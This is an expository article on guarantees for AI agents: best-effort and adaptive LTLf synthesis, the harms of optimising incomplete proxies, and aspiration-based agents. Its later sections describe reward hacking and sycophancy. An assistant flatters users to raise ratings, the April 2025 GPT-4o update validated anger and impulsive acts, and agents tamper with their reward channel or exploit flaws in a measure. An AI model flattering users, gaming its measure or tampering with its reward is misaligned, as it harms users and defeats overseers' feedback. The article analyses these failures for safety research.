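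Even if an agent recognizes every unfamiliar situation, asking for help is useful only if the adviser knows what to do. In their earlier paper, Plaut and colleagues recommend that high-stakes systems have an adviser who is almost always safe. If no such person exists, they suggest that it may be better not to use the system.

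## Doing the best when success cannot be ensured

Most of the guarantees so far have relied on probabilities, such as the chance that a booking succeeds or that a user prefers museums. Sometimes a designer knows what the environment can do but not how likely it is to do it. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2023) gives the example of a robot that has to build an arch out of blocks while a human beside it can move the blocks too. The human can always take the arch apart, so no strategy is sure to succeed. Standard methods would report that the goal is unrealisable and return no strategy. But the human might help, or might not interfere, so a robot that does nothing misses a chance to build the arch.

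These methods belong to reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of a strategy from a logical description of a goal and an environment. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) objected that most of the field aimed only at correctness in the worst case. They proposed further aims, including "Never Give Up": a system that can't always succeed should still succeed when it can. Best-effort synthesis turns this aim into a definition and an algorithm.

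### Writing down the goal

In this setting a goal is either met or not. Researchers usually write it in linear temporal logic (LTL), whose formulas describe sequences of steps. The simplest formulas are statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the parcel is in the office". LTL combines these with "and" and "not" and adds two operators for time. "Next p" is true at a step if p is true at the following step. "p until q" is true if q is true now or later and p is true at every step before that.

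Other expressions are abbreviations. "Eventually p" stands for "true until p", and "always p" stands for "not eventually not p". The operators can be nested, so a user can ask a robot to make sure that the lab is clean at some step and the office is clean at some later step. A version called LTLf applies the same formulas to sequences that end. It suits an agent with a task to finish, because anything required "eventually" must happen by the end of the sequence.

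The designer also describes the environment with a formula. The formula represents all the ways the environment can react that keep it true whatever the agent does, and there must be at least one. Bloem and colleagues illustrate why such a condition matters with a football coach who promises to win if none of the players gets injured. If the promise only means "either somebody gets injured or we win", the coach can keep it by injuring a player. Under the stricter reading that Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin use in *Best-Effort Synthesis*, "no player gets injured" can't serve as an assumption, because the environment can't stop a coach from injuring one.

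### Winning, dominant and best-effort strategies

An environment, in what follows, is a complete rule for how the world reacts to anything the agent might do. Let S(σ) be the set of permitted environments in which strategy σ meets the goal. Then:

- σ is winning if S(σ) contains every permitted environment.
- σ is dominant if S(σ) contains S(τ) for every other strategy τ.
- σ is best-effort if there is no strategy τ whose S(τ) contains all of S(σ) and something more.

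Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner looks after two rooms. At every step, dirt lands in one or both of them, and the robot sees where it landed but has time to clean only one room. Its goal is never to leave dirt behind. No strategy is winning, since both rooms may get dirty at once. But cleaning whichever room is dirty is dominant, because any other strategy that hasn't failed yet must have made the same moves, and once both rooms are dirty, every strategy fails.

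This example is adapted from one by Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin in *Reactive Synthesis of Dominant Strategies*. Their version also allows steps without any dirt. They say that a dominant strategy still exists, but their own definition seems to rule it out. After a step without dirt, the robot can clean either room. One possible environment then dirties both rooms if the robot cleaned the first and leaves them clean otherwise, while another does the reverse. Each choice succeeds in an environment where the other fails, so neither is dominant.

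The same thing happens when an agent has to call heads or tails before the environment shows a coin. Neither call is dominant, but both are best-effort. Aminof and colleagues describe a choice between best-effort strategies that aren't dominant as "always a gamble".

Every winning strategy is dominant, and every dominant strategy is best-effort. If a winning strategy exists, the best-effort strategies are exactly the winning ones, because a strategy that fails in even one environment is strictly worse than one that succeeds in all of them. By the same reasoning, if a dominant strategy exists, all best-effort strategies are dominant. A designer can therefore always ask for a best-effort strategy, and it will be winning or dominant whenever such a strategy exists.

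### Keeping the best status still available

Comparing strategies across every environment would be hopeless in practice, but there is an equivalent test that looks at one history at a time. A history is everything that the agent and the environment have done so far. After any history, a strategy has one of three statuses:

- Success is assured if the strategy meets the goal in every environment that fits the history.
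- Success is possible if it does so in some of these environments but not all.
- Success is impossible if it does so in none of them.

A strategy is best-effort if and only if, after every history it can reach, it has the highest status that any strategy could have there.

The test applies to what the strategy will go on to do. If an assistant postpones a booking every day, some other strategy may always be able to succeed from its current position. But the assistant's own status is "impossible" because it never books anything, so it fails the test.

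A strategy that fails the test after some history can't be best-effort, because the designer could replace everything it does from that point on with a strategy of higher status. The new version would do at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

Conversely, suppose that a strategy passes the test and a rival appears to beat it. At some point the two must act differently after the same history. If success was assured at that point, the first strategy can't fail, and if it was impossible, the rival can't succeed. If success was possible but not assured, there is an environment in which the first strategy succeeds after its action and the rival fails after its own, so the rival isn't better in the required sense.

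The test also explains why a best-effort strategy always exists. The agent can start with any strategy of the highest available status and follow it while it still has the highest status available. If the environment's behavior makes a higher status possible, the agent switches to a strategy that has it. A robot building an arch would work towards completing it as long as the human might cooperate, and would make sure to finish once the human could no longer prevent it.

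### Solving two games and combining them

The algorithm of Aminof and colleagues constructs such a strategy in advance. In the version for LTLf, it works as follows:

1. It translates the formulas for the goal and the environment into automata, which are machines with finitely many states that track how far each formula has come true. It then combines them into one game, whose positions record the states of all the automata.
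2. It solves the game against a hostile environment. It starts with the positions where the agent has succeeded, then adds every position where some action leads into this set however the environment reacts, and repeats this until it finds no more. For each new position it records the action. The agent can force success from any position in the final set, called the winning region. In this game the agent also counts as successful if the environment breaks its assumption.
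3. It finds the positions from which the environment can still keep its assumption, and rules out reactions that might lead outside them.
4. It solves the game again with a cooperative environment. It now adds a position if some action has at least one reaction that leads into the set, and success requires both the goal and the assumption to hold.
5. It combines the two solutions. Inside the winning region the agent follows the strategy from step 2, and elsewhere it follows the one from step 4. If neither gives an action, success is impossible and the agent may do anything.

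Suppose a robot in a lobby has to deliver a parcel to an office upstairs. It can wait, drop the parcel into a postbox and lose it, or ring for a porter, who may or may not come. If the porter comes, the robot gets upstairs, and from there it can always reach the office. In the hostile game, the winning region contains the office and the upstairs landing but not the lobby, because the porter might never come. The cooperative game adds the lobby, with "ring" as the action there. Under the combined strategy, the robot therefore rings until the porter comes and then goes to the office. It never posts the parcel, because that would make success impossible.

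### What the computation costs

Finding a best-effort strategy is 2EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the time it takes grows like an exponential of an exponential of the length of the formulas. For example, 2 to the power 2⁵ is about 4 billion, while 2 to the power 2⁶ is about 18 billion billion. But standard synthesis, which may return nothing, is in the same class, and so is finding a dominant strategy. The subtitle of *Best-Effort Synthesis*, "Doing Your Best Is Not Harder Than Giving Up", refers to this. The most natural earlier approach gave an upper bound with four stacked exponentials instead of two.

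In the LTLf version, the doubly exponential running time comes from translating formulas into automata, and the other steps take polynomial time in the size of the automata. De Giacomo and colleagues found that describing the environment as a planning domain, which lists the available actions and the possible reactions to them, reduces the running time. It then grows doubly exponentially only with the size of the goal, and singly exponentially with the number of basic facts in the domain. This helps because goals are usually shorter than descriptions of the world.

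De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2023), in *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis*, tested three implementations of the general algorithm on 100 problems, using a laptop and a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. In each problem, the environment can issue requests to add 1 to a binary counter of up to 10 bits, and the agent can grant or ignore each request. The goal is to get every bit to 1. The environment is assumed to issue at least K requests in a row, with K up to 10. If K is too small, the agent needs the environment's cooperation to reach the goal.

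None of the implementations could handle more than 8 bits within the limit. At 8 bits, two ran out of time once K reached 8, while the third solved all ten problems. The third translates the goal and the environment only once each and solves all its games on the same graph, which made it orders of magnitude faster than the others. Solving the cooperative game took less than 10 per cent of its total time, and on some problems it was faster than tools that search only for winning strategies.

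So in this test, doing one's best took little more computation than giving up. But an 8-bit counter has only 256 values, and a single family of artificial problems is weak evidence of how the method would perform in a travel assistant's world. The computation does take place before the agent acts, so it doesn't use up time the agent needs to meet a deadline.

### Two doors

Now suppose the robot can enter the office through either of two doors, and its battery lasts for only one attempt. Door A is open 99 per cent of the time and door B 1 per cent (both figures are invented). The description of the environment lists open and locked as possible states for each door but doesn't include these odds.

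Trying A and trying B each succeed in some environments where the other fails, so neither strategy is better in every environment and both are best-effort. A robot that always tries B therefore satisfies the theorem, even though it delivers about 1 parcel in 100 and could have delivered about 99 by trying A. If the user values a delivery at 1 and a failure at 0, the expected utility is 0.99 for A and 0.01 for B, so choosing B loses 0.98.

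The algorithm might choose B. When the symbolic implementation solves the cooperative game, it records an action for a position as soon as it finds a way to succeed from there, so it picks the route that could succeed in the fewest steps. If B is one step closer than A, the robot goes to B.

Aminof and colleagues acknowledge that if two strategies each succeed in a different environment, nobody can rank them without information about how much each environment matters. The definition is meant to rule out strategies that waste a chance and gain nothing in return, and it does. For example, neither standing still in front of the doors nor posting the parcel is best-effort.

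This leaves a lot open, because if there are finitely many environments, a strategy is best-effort exactly when it is the most likely to succeed under some set of odds that rules out no environment. For a best-effort strategy, such odds put nearly all the probability on the environments where it succeeds, spread evenly among them. Another strategy that fails in any of these loses more than it can gain elsewhere, and none succeeds in all of them and in others too. Conversely, a strategy that isn't best-effort is less likely to succeed than some other strategy whatever the odds. Trying B would therefore be right for a user who believed that B was usually open, but for a user who knows that it is usually locked, the robot isn't doing its best in any ordinary sense.

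This matters when people use the definition to assign blame. De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf*, hold that an agent has no excuse for a bad outcome if it could have prevented it with a strategy that dominates the one it chose. By this standard, a robot that tries B and finds it locked has an excuse, since B might have been open and A locked. Their reasoning assumes that the agent knows nothing about the environment beyond its formal description, so the excuse would not hold if the user had told the robot the odds.

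A designer could tell the robot more without using probabilities, for instance by adding the assumption that A is open. Trying A then becomes a winning strategy, and trying B is no longer best-effort. But A is sometimes locked, and a strategy that is best-effort under the assumption can do anything once the assumption fails. *Synthesizing Best-effort Strategies under Multiple Environment Specifications* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2021) deals with this by giving the agent several descriptions of the environment. If each description permits all the environments of the one before, there is always a strategy that is best-effort under all of them. With "A is open" as the normal case and "either door may be locked" as the general one, the robot has to try A first. If its battery unexpectedly lasted for a second attempt, it would also have to try B after finding A locked.

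Sorting environments into normal and unusual ones works when the odds are 99 to 1. It doesn't help much if door A is open 60 per cent of the time and door B 50 per cent, because neither is normally open or locked. The designer then needs a model that includes the odds, either a Markov decision process or something like the games in *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives* (2025), where chance affects the outcome and each player has a partial ranking of LTLf goals.

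If the designer knows the odds, maximising expected utility is compatible with best effort. As long as every environment has some chance of occurring, the strategy most likely to succeed is always best-effort. The best-effort requirement makes a difference only if the designer gave some environments a probability of zero, in which case it breaks ties in favour of strategies that would also cope with those environments.

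### Goals in tiers

Users often want more than a single pass-or-fail goal can express. In *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains*, De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2025) allow a list of increasingly hard goals, each of which includes the one before. Their example is a cleaning robot in a circular building, where the way to the labs leads through security gates that the building manager may close at any time. The user wants Office D cleaned, would prefer Lab II cleaned too, and would most like the lab cleaned first.

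The robot can be sure of the first goal only if it goes to Office D through the other offices, since the manager might lock it in a lab. On this route it can't clean the lab first, but it may be able to do so afterwards, so it cleans Office D and then goes on to the lab if the gates are open. De Giacomo and colleagues call this kind of strategy adaptive. At every step, the robot secures the hardest goal it can guarantee and, without putting that goal at risk, keeps open the hardest further goal it could reach if the environment cooperates. If the environment's behavior lets the robot guarantee a harder goal, the robot secures that one from then on.

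A best-effort strategy for any one of the goals wouldn't be enough. For the first goal alone, the robot could stop after cleaning Office D. For the second alone, it could go to the lab first and get locked in before cleaning the office.

The algorithm first solves the hostile and cooperative games for each goal. Then, for each pair of goals, it looks for a strategy that guarantees the easier one while keeping the harder one possible. At every step, the agent checks which goals are now certain or possible and takes its next action from the matching strategy. Ten goals make 45 pairs, so the work grows only with the square of the number of goals. De Giacomo and colleagues report no experiments with this algorithm.

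The paper states that an adaptive strategy always exists, but its definition of one seems to fail when an agent can wait indefinitely. Suppose a travel assistant has an offer for an ordinary ticket, the offer never expires, and a better one might turn up on any day. Accepting the ordinary ticket ends the search. Each day, the assistant could wait one more day and still be sure of getting the ordinary ticket, so the definition requires it to wait. But an assistant that waits forever may never get a ticket, which the definition also forbids. The published algorithm would accept the ordinary ticket at once and give up the chance of a better one. The problem disappears if the offer has a known last day.

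*Beyond admissibility* (Basset, 2018) describes a similar difficulty for goals measured by degree. In games with such goals, a strategy may be dominated even though no undominated strategy dominates it. Waiting up to ten days for the better ticket is worse than waiting up to eleven, which is worse than waiting up to twelve, and so on without end. Waiting forever doesn't dominate these strategies, because it fails if no better ticket ever appears.

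A user's goals may also not form a single ranked sequence. In *Optimal LTLf Synthesis*, Cao, Schewe and colleagues (2026) study an agent that may be unable to achieve all its goals together. In one method, the agent commits in advance to a largest possible set of goals that it can guarantee. Another method maximises the goals actually met, which may differ between runs. A refinement adopts stronger guarantees when the environment makes them possible. In their experiments, all the variants solved a large share of the test problems within the time limit.

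Like the two doors, the tiers don't account for probability. An adaptive strategy never gives up a certain success for a chance of a better one, however likely the better one is. Suppose the user values a clean Office D at 4, both rooms at 8 and both with the lab first at 10, and that a robot trapped on its way to the lab achieves nothing. If the manager closes the gates 1 per cent of the time, going to the lab first is worth 9.9 on average. The adaptive strategy is worth 0.99 × 8 + 0.01 × 4 = 7.96, so the robot's caution loses the user about 1.9. The adaptive strategy is better only if the manager closes the gates more than a third of the time.

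## When the measure of satisfaction is incomplete

The cleaning robot's user could specify exactly which rooms they wanted cleaned. More often, a designer has to give the agent something measurable, such as star ratings, clicks or completed bookings. Such a measure is a proxy if it omits part of what the user cares about. An agent that maximises a proxy has reason to give up whatever the proxy omits, so it can satisfy every optimality theorem while its user gets less and less of what they care about.

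### Ten units of money

Suppose a user gives a travel assistant 10 units of money to divide between a hotel and excursions. Each extra unit matters less than the one before, so the user's true utility is

√(money for the hotel) + √(money for excursions)

The most the user can get is 2 × √5, or 4.47, from an even split. If the assistant's measure of success covers only the hotel, it spends all 10 units there and the user gets √10, or 3.16. This is an avoidable loss of 1.31 by the user's measure, even though the assistant has no regret by its own.

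The problem may not show at first. Suppose the assistant starts from a provisional booking that spends 2 units on each item and leaves 6 unspent. It then improves the hotel step by step, spending the remaining 6 units before it cuts the excursions.

| Hotel (the proxy) | Excursions | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| 5 | 2 | 3.65 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

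The proxy and the true utility rise together until the hotel gets 8 units, so anyone who checked the proxy before then would have found it reliable. After that, every gain in the proxy makes the user worse off. An assistant that ran out of time at 8 units would have served its user better than one that provably maximized the proxy.

### When optimising a proxy becomes harmful

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when this happens in general. They describe the state of the world by L attributes and assume that:

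1. The user's true utility U is continuous and increases strictly with every attribute.
2. Resources are limited. A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost function C is continuous and also increases strictly with every attribute. Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
3. The proxy covers only some of the L attributes, and it is continuous and increases strictly with each of those.
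4. The agent changes the world gradually, through feasible states only. In the long run it brings the proxy as close as possible to its highest feasible value, or raises it forever if there is no such value.

Their first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits, such as the excursions, ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the agent could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise a measured attribute, which would increase the proxy further.

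An omitted attribute at its minimum isn't necessarily a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. Their main theorem concerns how bad things can get, and it depends on a condition called compactness. For every level of utility u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u must be closed and limited in every direction. Roughly, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually reach a state that is either unaffordable or worse than u. The theorem states that this condition holds if and only if the following is true:

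An incomplete proxy omits at least one attribute that the true utility depends on. For any such attribute k and any utility level u, however low, there is a number B such that if k can fall below B, optimising the proxy eventually brings the true utility down to u or lower.

An example in Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* satisfies the condition. The world has two attributes, happiness and beauty, and the true utility is their sum. A state is feasible if 2 to the power of happiness plus 2 to the power of beauty is at most 20, so each further unit of either uses up twice as much of that limit as the last. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a true utility of 6.64. If the proxy is happiness alone and beauty can't fall below 0, the agent ends with a happiness of 4.25 and no beauty. If beauty could fall to −10, the agent would push it there to gain another 0.07 of happiness, and the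 true utility would be −5.68. If beauty could fall to −100, the true utility would be about −96.

Compactness fails if one attribute always adds more utility per unit of cost than the others. Suppose a unit of beauty costs the same as a unit of happiness but adds twice as much utility, however much beauty there already is. An agent that measures only beauty then does exactly what the user would want. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that compactness holds if costs and utilities add up across attributes, the cost of a further unit never falls below some fixed amount, and the utility gained per unit of cost shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows.

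The model also applies to a website that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they measure only revenue and engagement. In a simulation, total utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell. It eventually dropped below its starting level whichever two attributes the designers measured.

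Neth accepts the mathematics but argues that compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak in one respect, because the theorem predicts harm only if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. If happiness and beauty both start at 2, the true utility rises from 4 to 4.25, so the user gains from an agent that ignores beauty. The condition is also too strong, because no utility function with a lowest possible value can satisfy it, and proxies can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. In the money example, the user's utility can't fall below zero, so the theorem about unlimited harm doesn't apply, yet the user still loses 1.31.

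Neth proposes two other conditions. Under "Minimal Balance", in every state that is best for the user, at least one attribute that the proxy omits is above its minimum. The agent then can't reach any such state, because it drives every omitted attribute to its minimum. Under "Actual Balance", some omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Fully optimising the proxy then leaves the user worse off than doing nothing.

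In the money example, Minimal Balance holds because the best split includes some excursions. Actual Balance depends on the starting point. A user who starts with 2 units of each has a utility of 2.83 and gains from the assistant's work, while one who starts with 3 of each has a utility of 3.46 and loses 0.30. These conditions seem closer to what a user would want to know. They are also easier to meet, since Actual Balance needs only a ranking of states rather than exact utilities. But like the original theorem, they concern the long run and don't show when the harm begins.

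### Freezing, updating and stopping

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. In one, the agent leaves every omitted attribute exactly as it found it. If the proxy gives the true utility of each state while these attributes stay fixed, every gain in the proxy is a gain for the user. In the money example, the assistant would stop at 8 units for the hotel and 2 for excursions, with a utility of 4.24. But the designer omitted these attributes because nobody could list or measure them, so the agent can't easily check that it has left them alone.

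The other remedy is for the user to keep changing the proxy. This doesn't work with just any agent. A wasteful one might destroy a great deal of some omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and against such an agent the user's safest course is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, which lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for the measured ones. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of cost when it increases slightly:

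sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

If the proxy covers the attributes with the highest sensitivities, any increase in the proxy also increases the true utility, provided the agent stays close enough to the current state. The user lets the agent work for a while, recalculates the sensitivities and issues a new proxy. With 8 units for the hotel and 2 for excursions, the sensitivities are 0.18 and 0.35, so the user should now have the assistant maximise excursions. At 5 units each, the sensitivities are equal and the user should stop the assistant. If the user forgets, the assistant will spend everything on excursions and the utility will again be 3.16. The agent must also work slowly enough for the user to keep up.

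Either remedy alone improves on the starting point, but only combining them is proven to reach the best state. In each round, the proxy covers the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the agent keeps all others constant. The proof assumes compactness, a utility function without increasing returns and a cost function without decreasing costs.

Neth objects that anyone calculating these sensitivities would have to measure every attribute and the true utility, and so would hardly need a proxy. This is a strong objection to the combined method, which needs the most information. Neth makes a more modest suggestion that the user notice only whether things are getting better or worse, stop the agent when they get worse, and then look for a better proxy. In the money example, a user who reacts immediately keeps 4.24, and one who reacts a step late keeps 4.00.

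Even this is demanding, because harm may appear long after the agent has caused it, or something unrelated may be making things worse. The agent also has to let the user stop it. Treating the proxy as evidence about the user's preferences, as assistance games do, would give the agent a reason to do so.

### Satisfied users and good ratings

What users say about their satisfaction is the closest proxy for it. But a user's preferences can be fulfilled without the user saying so, and a user can report satisfaction with an outcome they would reject if they understood it. A rating reflects what the user knows and feels when they give it, so it misses faults they haven't noticed yet. The agent can also often influence the rating directly.

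Suppose the travel assistant asks for a rating as soon as it books a trip. Trip B with an honest description gets an average rating of 8. Trip C gets 9 if the assistant praises the user's taste. An assistant that maximises ratings will book C and add the praise. The reported satisfaction is 9, but C is worth only 4 to the user. An attempt at B is worth 6.3 on average, allowing for bookings that fail, so the user loses 2.3 on average.

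Something similar happened with ChatGPT when an update on 25 April 2025 made its GPT-4o model noticeably more sycophantic, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI named mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour among its concerns, and began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

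*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025) quotes a first statement in which OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) adds that the training had given too much weight to users' immediate "thumbs up" signals. A summary on a developer forum, *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update*, reports that the update had done well in offline evaluations and limited user tests. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company didn't give their doubts enough weight.

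The update combined several changes, and the new signal from user feedback was only one likely cause. But the case fits the pattern in the table, since the measures looked good while the model was getting worse for its users. It also bears on Neth's advice to stop when things get worse, because people noticed the problem before the release but the company trusted the numbers instead.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to revise how it collects feedback and to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Asking users later how satisfied they are should help with faults they eventually discover, such as a bad hotel or wrong advice, but less with faults they never discover. For example, someone who has come to depend on a flattering assistant may still give it a top rating a year later.

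### Learning the reward from people's judgments

Companies collect such feedback because nobody can write down a reward for a helpful conversation. Even if the reward hypothesis is true and a suitable reward exists, somebody still has to find it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, which objected to the priors in assistance games, proposes to learn the reward separately from the behaviour. It works as follows:

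1. The agent produces samples of behaviour, and the user judges them, often by choosing the better of two.
2. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these judgments.
3. The agent learns by reinforcement learning to maximise the predicted reward.
4. The user judges samples of the new behaviour, and the process repeats.

For comparisons, designers commonly assume that the user prefers sample A to sample B with probability

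1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r is the reward. If users prefer A 73 per cent of the time, the reward model learns to score it about 1 higher than B. The method depends on the idea that judging a result is often easier than producing it. Most travellers can recognise a good itinerary, though few could write a program that finds one. For results that are hard to judge, the proposal is to train further agents to help the user evaluate them.

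The reward model is itself a proxy, learned from a limited number of judgments. The agent searches for whatever the reward model scores highest, which may be something no user has ever seen. Neth points out that Leo Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that when they trained agents on simplified reward models, true performance first rose and then fell. Collecting new judgments as the agent changes can correct such errors. Another technique is to require the agent to do well on several reward models. Neth replies that there can still be something none of these proxies measures, and attributes the sycophancy and deception of some language models to training on what users like. More judgments of the same kind would therefore not prevent flattery, because the reward model would correctly predict users' judgments that were themselves at fault.

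### Agents that tamper with their reward

An agent might also interfere with the process that produces its reward, for example by changing the page where users enter their ratings. Researchers call this reward tampering or, when the agent takes control of the signal itself, wireheading. An ordinary reinforcement learner has a strong incentive to do this if it can, because its objective is to maximize the number it receives.

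In 2016, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter proposed a formal answer called value reinforcement learning. Their agent tries to maximise the user's utility function and treats rewards as evidence about what that function is. It starts with a prior over possible utility functions and updates that prior as rewards arrive.

This alone isn't enough. Suppose half of all users would value a day of museums at 10 and the other half at 0. If the assistant books museums honestly, it expects a rating of 10 or 0 with equal probability, for an average value of 5. If it also alters the page so that the rating always reads 10, it can foresee the 10 and conclude that the user loves museums, so tampering seems to be worth 10 to the user.

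Everitt and Hutter therefore allow an action a only if two predictions agree for every possible reward r:

P(reward r | a) = P(utility r | a)

The left side comes from the agent's model of the world, which includes the rating page and anything that might distort it. The right side comes from the agent's beliefs about the action's results and the user's preferences. For the honest booking, both sides give a rating of 10 a probability of one half. For the altered page, the left side gives it a probability of 1 while the right side still gives one half, so the agent isn't allowed to alter the page. Among the permitted actions, the agent's estimate of an action's value provably equals the expected utility of its results under the agent's current beliefs. A manipulated signal can't raise this estimate, and the designer doesn't need to list the forbidden kinds of tampering in advance.

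The condition would also exclude flattery if the agent's model predicted that praise raises ratings regardless of the trip. But the two predictions have to agree for honest actions, which is hard to arrange when ratings are noisy, and the designer has to supply a sensible prior over utility functions. The method also protects only the channel between the user and the agent. If a user rates a trip 10 because they don't know that the hotel has no fire exits, the agent will learn the wrong utility function without tampering with anything.

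### Meeting a target instead of maximising

All of these methods try to improve what the agent maximises. Another approach is to give the agent a target and let it stop there. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) presents such a design, which grew out of a project led by Jobst Heitzig. The target, or "aspiration", is a value or a range of values for the expected total of some measure. More of the measure doesn't have to be better, so it could be the temperature of a room or the number of apples in a kitchen.

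If there is only one decision, the agent can meet the target by choosing at random with the right probabilities. Suppose one action is worth 2, another is worth 10 and the target is 5. If the agent takes the action worth 10 with probability p, it needs

10p + 2(1 − p) = 5

so p is 3/8.

When there are several decisions, the agent passes the target on from step to step. In the simplest version, with a single measure and a single target value, it proceeds as follows:

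1. Before starting, it works backwards from the end to find the range of expected totals that it could still achieve from each state and after each action.
2. In the current state, it gives every action a target of its own. This is the current target if it lies within the action's range, and otherwise the nearest end of that range.
3. It picks one action whose target is no higher than the current one and another whose target is no lower, and chooses between them with probabilities that make the average equal to the current target.
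4. It takes the chosen action, sees what happens, and sets a new target at the same relative position in the new state's range. If the action's target was halfway up the action's range, the new target is halfway up the range of the new state.

Suppose a user wants an average of 7 hours of sightseeing on a two-day trip. On the first day the assistant can book a 4-hour walk in the old town or a boat to an island. The boat trip provides 7 hours of sightseeing, but half the time it is cancelled and provides none. The second day offers a short or a long tour, lasting 1 or 5 hours in the town and 2 or 6 hours on the island.

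With the walk, the average total can range from 5 to 9 hours. With the boat, the total can range from 9 to 13 hours if the boat runs and from 1 to 5 if it doesn't, so the average can also range from 5 to 9. The target of 7 is halfway up both ranges, and the assistant may choose either option. After the walk, the target for the second day is 3, halfway between 1 and 5, and the assistant tosses a coin to choose between the two tours. After the boat, the target is 4 on the island or 3 in the town, for an expected total of 11 or 3 hours. Both the walk and the boat therefore give an average total of 7 hours.

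The proof also works backwards. When the trip is over, the remaining target is 0 and the agent has met it. Suppose the agent can meet any feasible target from every later state. The ends of an action's range are the averages of the matching ends of the possible next states' ranges, plus whatever the step itself adds. So if the agent aims halfway up each next state's range, its average total after taking the action is halfway up the action's range, and the same holds for any other relative position. Each action therefore meets its own target on average, and choosing among the actions with the probabilities in step 3 meets the current target on average. Repeating this argument back to the first decision completes the proof.

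The theorem assumes that the agent's model has the right probabilities, that there are finitely many states, and that the agent never returns to a state it has left. The original target must also lie within the starting range, because no policy could meet a target outside it.

A guarantee about the average may be much weaker than a user expects. The boat leads to 1, 5, 9 or 13 hours of sightseeing with equal probability, while the walk leads to 5 or 9. An assistant that chose the boat could also compensate for luck by booking the short tour if the boat ran and the long one if it didn't. The total would then be 9 or 5 hours, still averaging 7, but the rule for passing on targets doesn't do this. Dima and colleagues suggest using the agent's freedom in choosing actions to keep the variation small, which here would favour the walk.

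### Targets for several measures at once

Dima and colleagues extend the guarantee to any number of measures. A user might ask for 10 pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, at an average price of no more than 1 euro. The target is then a region in a space with one dimension for each measure. This region must be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

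The totals the agent could achieve usually form a complicated shape in this space. The algorithm replaces it with a simpler shape that fits inside, a triangle for two measures or a pyramid with four corners for three. Each corner is the expected total of one reference policy. At each decision, the agent shifts a copy of the target region into the corresponding shape for an action and shrinks the copy if it doesn't fit. It picks one action freely, adds others that pull the average back towards the target, and sets the probabilities so that the freely chosen action is as likely as possible.

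Once the agent has its reference policies, the time for each decision grows in proportion to the number of actions and as a polynomial in the number of measures. Dima and colleagues have not proved how long it takes to find suitable reference policies. In their experiments with small random environments, the number of attempts needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of measures.

Averages are a natural standard when the measures record events. If a measure is 1 when an event happens and 0 when it doesn't, its average is the event's probability. A user could ask for at least a 95 per cent chance of arriving on time and at most a 2 per cent chance of exceeding the budget. If the target is feasible and the model is right, the agent meets both limits.

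### What the user gives up

If the measure is sound, a target below the maximum leaves the user worse off. With actions worth 2 and 10 and a target of 5, the user loses 5 compared with an agent that takes the better action. In the terms used for the other guarantees, the designer has chosen to accept an avoidable loss. The user could raise the target to 10, but the agent would then be a maximiser again.

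The loss can be worthwhile if the measure may be wrong. For example, the action that scores 10 might really be worth −10, while the one that scores 2 is certainly worth 2.

| Agent | Value if the measure is right | Value if it is wrong | Largest loss against the better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the action that scores 10 | 10 | −10 | 12 |
| Takes the action that scores 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Meets a target of 5 | 5 | −2.5 | 5 |

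Of these three, the agent with a target has the smallest loss in the worst case. But its average value always lies between those of the two actions, so it is never the best choice for someone who knows how likely the measure is to be wrong. If that probability is below 40 per cent, the user should prefer the action that scores 10, and if it is above 40 per cent, the one that scores 2. Mixing the two actions makes sense only if nobody can reasonably estimate the probability.

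The case for targets is better when there are many possible plans. Suppose a thousand plans would satisfy the user, and one more exploits a flaw in the measure to score the highest. A maximiser will choose that last plan. An agent that picks at random among plans with an acceptable score has at most about one chance in a thousand of choosing it. Dima and colleagues similarly argue that an action chosen at random is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

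This design also differs from satisficing, since an agent that accepts anything above a threshold may still maximise. Under this design, if an agent starts with the target "at least 5", the ranges it passes on can later end below the highest achievable value, and from then on it cannot maximise.

### A modest target on a bad measure

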